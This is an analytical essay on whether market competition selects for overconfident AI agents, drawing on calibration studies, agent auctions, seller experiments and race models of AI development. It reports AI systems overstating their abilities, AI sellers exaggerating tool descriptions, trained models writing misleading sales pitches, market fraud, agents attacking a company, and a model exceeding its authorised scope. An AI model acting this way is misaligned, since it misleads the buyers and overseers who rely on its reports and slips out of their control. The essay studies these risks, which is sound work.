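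Outside such experiments, users may not learn about mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a model that had been wrong on the previous four trials persuaded people as often as one that had been right. The researchers warn that users without quick, accurate feedback may keep relying on such models. Even when participants learned that the advice was consistently unhelpful, their reliance fell to about the level of chance only if they were already very confident in their own answer.

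This is a weaker penalty than the candidates in Tenney and colleagues' experiments received, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Participants in those experiments could compare the confident candidate with a cautious one, while someone using a single chatbot can compare it only with her own opinion.

A chatbot's plain statement gives no level of confidence that a user can later hold against it, although chatbots should find it harder than people to escape blame because their claims are in writing. Developers also warn users about errors, as with ChatGPT's notice that it "can make mistakes", which gives the developers a kind of plausible deniability for every answer.

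According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), which reviews earlier research, users also tend to trust answers with references even when the sources are irrelevant or do not exist, but their trust usually falls when they look the sources up.

### Buyers who can measure accuracy

A company that buys a model to process thousands of similar documents can judge accuracy more easily than an individual user can. It can test competing models on cases whose answers it already knows, so it does not have to rely on how sure they sound.

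In the example, the guessing model would give such a buyer 6 more right answers than the cautious one but also 24 more wrong ones. If each right answer adds 1 point and each wrong answer takes away *z*, the buyer should choose the guessing model only when *z* is less than 6/24, or a quarter. It may be that low for suggested report titles, which people can reject at a glance, but not for drug doses.

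There is little published evidence on how often companies test models this way. A company that buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions may judge it by how satisfied the customers are rather than by its accuracy, and most customers cannot check the answers.

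## Could competition among AI agents or their deployers favour overconfidence?

Companies have begun to use language models as AI agents, which take many steps toward a goal, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. Agents may compete for jobs, and the companies that build or deploy them compete for customers. A buyer who has to choose an agent before seeing its work, like an employer interviewing a candidate, may rely on what the agent reports about itself. Competition could then favour agents that overstate their chance of success.

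### The contest model applied to AI agents

In the contest model, people who overrate their strength become more common when the prize is large enough relative to the losses from fighting over it. Johnson and Fowler thought the same logic could apply to firms, banks and armies, which can copy their more successful rivals. Whether it applies to AI agents depends on what they compete for, who bears the losses when they fail, how well they can judge their rivals, and how successful strategies spread.

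AI agents usually compete for a job and the payment for it. In the model, the stronger claimant always wins a fight. This fits cases where a buyer has several agents attempt the same job and pays only for the best result. More often, the buyer picks one agent from its description or bid and never learns how the others would have done. An overconfident agent can then beat a more capable one that is also competing for the job, which never happens in the model.

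The cost of competing includes the agents' computing time and any damage they do. Suppose a job is worth 1 to an agent's deployer and competing for it costs 2. If the deployer bears the full cost, the prize-to-cost ratio is 0.5, below the threshold of about 0.7, so selection favours slight underconfidence. But selection depends only on the costs that fall on whoever decides which agents to keep. If customers and strangers bear three quarters of the same total cost, the deployer bears only 0.5 and the ratio rises to 2. Selection then favours agents that overrate themselves by about half a standard deviation of the error in judging rivals.

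In Johnson and Fowler's simulations, the threshold fell to 0.45 when the winner's costs were a fifth of the loser's, as might happen if buyers covered the winner's computing costs.

The model also requires rivals to be uncertain about each other's strength. Published test scores show roughly how capable each AI model is, but they poorly predict how it will do on a particular job. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, point out that an agent combines a model with tools and information from its operator, which outsiders may not see. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes how, under current protocols, an agent either lists a skill or does not, so one that succeeds 60% of the time can make the same claim as one that succeeds 95% of the time.

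Agents' mistakes may be less independent than the model assumes. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three AI models predict whether they would solve each of 100 programming tasks. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. If every agent overrates itself on the same tasks, an overconfident agent can take few prizes unopposed, so it gains less from its overconfidence.

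Competition can select among AI agents even though they do not reproduce, because developers keep the versions that sell, buyers switch to agents that seem successful, and sellers imitate each other. Copying a model can be more exact than human inheritance. Every copy has the same tendencies, whereas genes seem to account for less than a fifth of the differences in overconfidence between people. But unlike natural selection, a developer can also change the next version on purpose.

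### Choosing agents by their own estimates

A buyer who doesn't prefer confidence for its own sake can still end up with an overconfident agent. Suppose ten agents each succeed 60% of the time. Each estimates its own chance of success with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the buyer hires the one with the highest estimate. The highest of ten such errors averages about 1.54 standard deviations, so the hired agent reports a chance of about 75% on average.

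| Agents competing | Winner's average estimate | Winner's real chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 66% | 60% |
| 10 | 75% | 60% |
| 100 | 85% | 60% |

No agent in this example overrates itself on average, but the buyer picks whichever one happened to overrate itself the most. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

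The estimates are still useful if the agents differ in ability. Suppose their real chances of success also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points around 60%. The agent with the highest estimate out of ten then reports about 82% and succeeds about 71% of the time. Hiring that agent is better than hiring at random, which succeeds 60% of the time, as long as the buyer does not count on 82%.

A lasting bias has a bigger effect than luck. If one of ten equally able agents always overreports by 10 points, it wins about 34% of the jobs, and each of the others wins about 7%. Buyers or developers who kept whichever agent won most often would spread the bias, even though the biased agent does the work no better than its rivals.

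Fradkin and Krishnan's experiment shows how much an AI model's stated confidence can affect whether it gets work. They asked six models to estimate their chances of completing each of 93 programming tasks, then compared the estimates with the results. Each model completed between 75% and 81% of the tasks. They used the estimates to work out the lowest price at which each model should accept each job if buyers paid only for success and a failure cost the model $2. In simulated auctions, a model won the job if this price was below a random limit between $0 and $1.

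Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the only model that overestimated itself on average. It predicted a success rate of 92.9% but achieved 80.6%, and it won 84.6% of its auctions. GPT-5.2 had the same actual success rate but predicted 63.2%, and it won 5.4% of its auctions.

An agent that wins more jobs does not always earn more. Suppose three agents each succeed 81% of the time but state different chances of success. In the table, the same auction rules apply, computing costs are ignored, and the winner is paid the random limit.

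| Stated chance | Lowest price it accepts | Auctions won | Average profit if its deployer pays for failures | Average profit if customers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | $1.17 | 0% | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| 81% | $0.47 | 53% | $0.11 | $0.32 |
| 93% | $0.15 | 85% | $0.07 | $0.40 |

The overconfident agent wins the most jobs, but the accurate one earns more when deployers pay for their own agents' failures. Copying the agent that wins the most jobs therefore favours overconfidence, while copying the most profitable agent favours it only if someone other than the deployer pays for the failures.

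Gemini 3 Pro Preview also made the largest profit in Fradkin and Krishnan's simulation, about $0.30 per task. That is closer to its figure in the last column than to the one in the column before, so failures seem to have reduced its profit less than a $2 penalty would suggest, although averages can hide differences between tasks.

Each model in that simulation bid alone against the random limit. In a separate test, the six models competed for 50 tasks, and stating a higher chance of success raised a model's score. They solved 29 tasks in one run and 23 in another under nominally the same conditions. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the drop mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won more tasks and performed poorly. But with that much variation between runs, it is hard to tell how much harm the overconfident bids did.

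### How well models judge their own chances

Difficulty seems to affect agents' confidence much as it affects people's. On Fradkin and Krishnan's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated its chances of success at 76.5% and succeeded 80.6% of the time. Kaddour and colleagues used harder tasks and had each model judge work completed by an agent built on that model. Opus 4.5 estimated a 61% chance of success when the true rate was 27%, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% against a true rate of 35%, and Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against 22%. The two studies differ in other ways, but the pattern matches Moore and Healy's finding that people overestimate their scores on hard quizzes. A market for hard jobs might therefore be full of overconfident agents even without selection for overconfidence.

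Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models correct these estimates after failing. They offered each model nine programming contracts in turn, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete half of them, and accepting everything would only break even. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success.

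Barkan and colleagues found that every AI model they tested was overconfident, but made roughly rational decisions given its own estimates. The models therefore made poor decisions because they misjudged their ability, not because they had a taste for risk. Observing behaviour alone cannot separate these two causes in the contest model, but Barkan and colleagues could separate them because they measured both estimates and choices.

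Some models learned from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers, which is the right proportion. But its estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate, so it had become more cautious but not much better at judging itself. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Developers have since replaced both models.

Facing an opponent can make a model more overconfident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy questions in pairs and privately estimate their chances of winning after each of three speeches. The two sides' chances should add up to 100%, but the average estimate rose from 73% to 83%. When the researchers had models debate copies of themselves and told them their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the estimates still rose from 50% to 57%.

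In another version, models debating copies of themselves were told that their opponents would see their estimates. They gave almost the same figures as models whose estimates stayed private, so bluffing probably doesn't explain the overconfidence. The experiment does not test selection, because nobody kept or discarded models based on their debate results.

### Models that compete for customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) selected for success by having a small language model write competing sales pitches for a product and training it on the ones simulated customers chose. A second method also trained it to predict the customers' reasons. El and Zou then used another model to find pitches that misrepresented the product.

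| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and reasons | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and reasons | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

Misleading pitches became more common in every case, but the increase was largest in the model that gained almost no sales, so the false claims were probably not what won over the customers and may have been a side effect of the training. When El and Zou instead trained the models to write popular social media posts, false information increased in Qwen's posts and decreased in Llama's.

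Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, used a setup closer to a real market. They took ten data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and ran every tool on every question to find out which could answer it. AI sellers then wrote the tools' descriptions, and AI buyers chose a tool for each question from the descriptions alone. The researchers told each seller only that its goal was to get its tool selected more often. Before each new round, sellers saw every description and how often buyers had chosen each tool, and could rewrite their own descriptions.

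With all five seller models, the descriptions came to exaggerate what the tools could do. The most capable tool's share of choices fell by at least ten percentage points in seven of ten combinations of seller model and platform. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild, other capable tools gained most of the lost share, and buyers did about as well as before.

With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied the most popular descriptions until they all looked alike. The claims then no longer helped buyers choose, just as confidence doesn't help an interviewer when every candidate sounds sure, and buyers mostly picked whichever tool came first in the list. On Amazon, their success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random, and they often chose tools that could answer almost nothing.

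These claims were closer to bluffing than to overconfidence, because each seller had a sample of its tool's output that contradicted many of the claims. The exaggeration became mild when an added sentence asked sellers to claim only what their tools returned. Every seller in a market used the same model, so the experiment cannot show whether sellers that exaggerate drive out restrained ones.

None of these experiments directly tests whether competition selects for overconfidence. El and Zou selected for winning messages but measured false claims about products, while the studies of self-assessment did not copy the winners. A direct test could start with equally able agents that differ in how highly they rate themselves, repeatedly replace those that win the fewest jobs with copies of those that win the most, and then ask the survivors for private estimates of their own ability.

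### What could hold overconfident agents back

Developers can choose to select for calibration. Kaddour and colleagues asked models to look for bugs in finished work before estimating whether it was right, which reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. The bug search also roughly doubled the cost of each review, from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered estimates equally for good and bad work, and statistically adjusting the model's ordinary estimates to match actual results worked better.

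Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a summary of its own past results. The average estimated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the real success rate of 79.0%, but average profit per task barely changed ($0.085 before and $0.082 after). The estimates became more accurate on average but still did not predict which tasks the models would fail.

A developer may have little reason to correct its agent's overconfidence if the agent then loses jobs to overconfident rivals. It has more reason to do so if the marketplace corrects every agent's claims. *Agora* (2026) describes an auction that assigns tasks based on agents' calibrated confidence, after allowing for price and speed.

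A platform could also log every job an agent takes. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a job market in which clients consider an agent's reputation as well as its price. Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms show each tool's past outputs beside its description. Someone has to check the results for such records to be useful, and the records are a weaker guide once a developer changes the model.

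Only some market rules make failure expensive for sellers. In the market described in *Diagon* (2026), an agent that wins a job keeps at least half of its bid even if the buyer dislikes the work. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), a seller earns $4 from honestly selling a good product and $6 from passing off a bad one as good, while the deceived buyer loses $4. Sellers in that market earn the most by cheating unless the platform enforces honesty.

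Repeated dealings may not be enough to discourage overconfidence when the buyers are also AI systems. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), sellers got away with widespread fraud because buyers paid attention mostly to prices. Sellers who were sincerely overconfident rather than dishonest could escape punishment in the same way.

### When any one developer can act

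Competition can also put a harmful system on the market even when no developer is generally overconfident. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. Whoever overestimates the benefits most will act, even if everyone else thinks acting is a bad idea.

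Suppose five developers are each considering a release whose true value to the world is −1. Each estimates its value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. One developer alone would release it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

1 − 0.841⁵ ≈ 58%

With ten developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 82%. Developers that go ahead value the release at about +0.5 on average, even though errors across all developers average zero. If overconfidence led every developer to overrate the release by a further 0.5, the chance that at least one of five would go ahead would rise to 84%.

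Two of the model's assumptions may not hold for AI companies. Developers who read the same research and run the same tests probably make similar mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance would stay at 16% however many developers there were. Developers also have commercial reasons to release products, which would raise the chance.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that developers share their evidence, defer to a group decision, or each allow for the possibility that they alone think the release is worthwhile. If the true values of possible releases are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for four developers is for each to go ahead only if its own estimate is above 1. This lowers the chance that one of them makes the harmful release from 50% to 9%, but it also lowers the chance of a release with a true value of +0.5 from 99% to 77%.

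The critical essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support discouraging people from acting alone. The case for restraint is strongest when nobody can undo the action, as when a developer publishes a model that anyone can download and copy.

### Races between developers

Competition can also make developers careless about risks they fully understand. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; a version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

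How far teams cut corners depends partly on enmity, *e*, which is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or full safety if this is above 1. When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both choose full safety.

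Knowing more about capabilities usually increases the danger. The table shows the result for two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, which makes skill matter more than in the previous example.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Both teams' | 42% |

A team has a reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that its rival is close behind. In the contest model, by contrast, people who know their rivals' strength exactly never fight.

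No team in the race model holds a false belief, so a company's recklessness is not by itself evidence of overconfidence. Overrating its own capability could even make a team more careful at first. Suppose enmity is 1 and both teams know that the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it wrongly thinks it is ahead by 0.5, it chooses 0.5, but its rival can now win by choosing a level just below 0.2. That would raise the chance of disaster from 70% to about 80%, because the less careful team would win.

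### What two companies did in 2026

Two leading developers' conduct in 2026 gives mixed evidence of such a race. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This resembles the race model, in which the leader can take more care when its rivals are further behind.

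OpenAI accepted delays to its own models after safety problems. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

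We would not expect these decisions in a simple race, since a pause gives rivals time to catch up. They make more sense if OpenAI expected much of the harm from another failure to fall on itself. The companies' actions are not directly comparable, though, because Anthropic changed a rule about what it would do in future, while OpenAI made decisions about particular models after specific problems.

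Neither company's decisions show what its leaders privately believed. A company might release a risky model because it overrates its safeguards, because it expects a rival to release something similar anyway, or because it judges the risk accurately and accepts it. If companies published their risk estimates before each release, outsiders could compare them with later incidents and see whether the estimates were too low.
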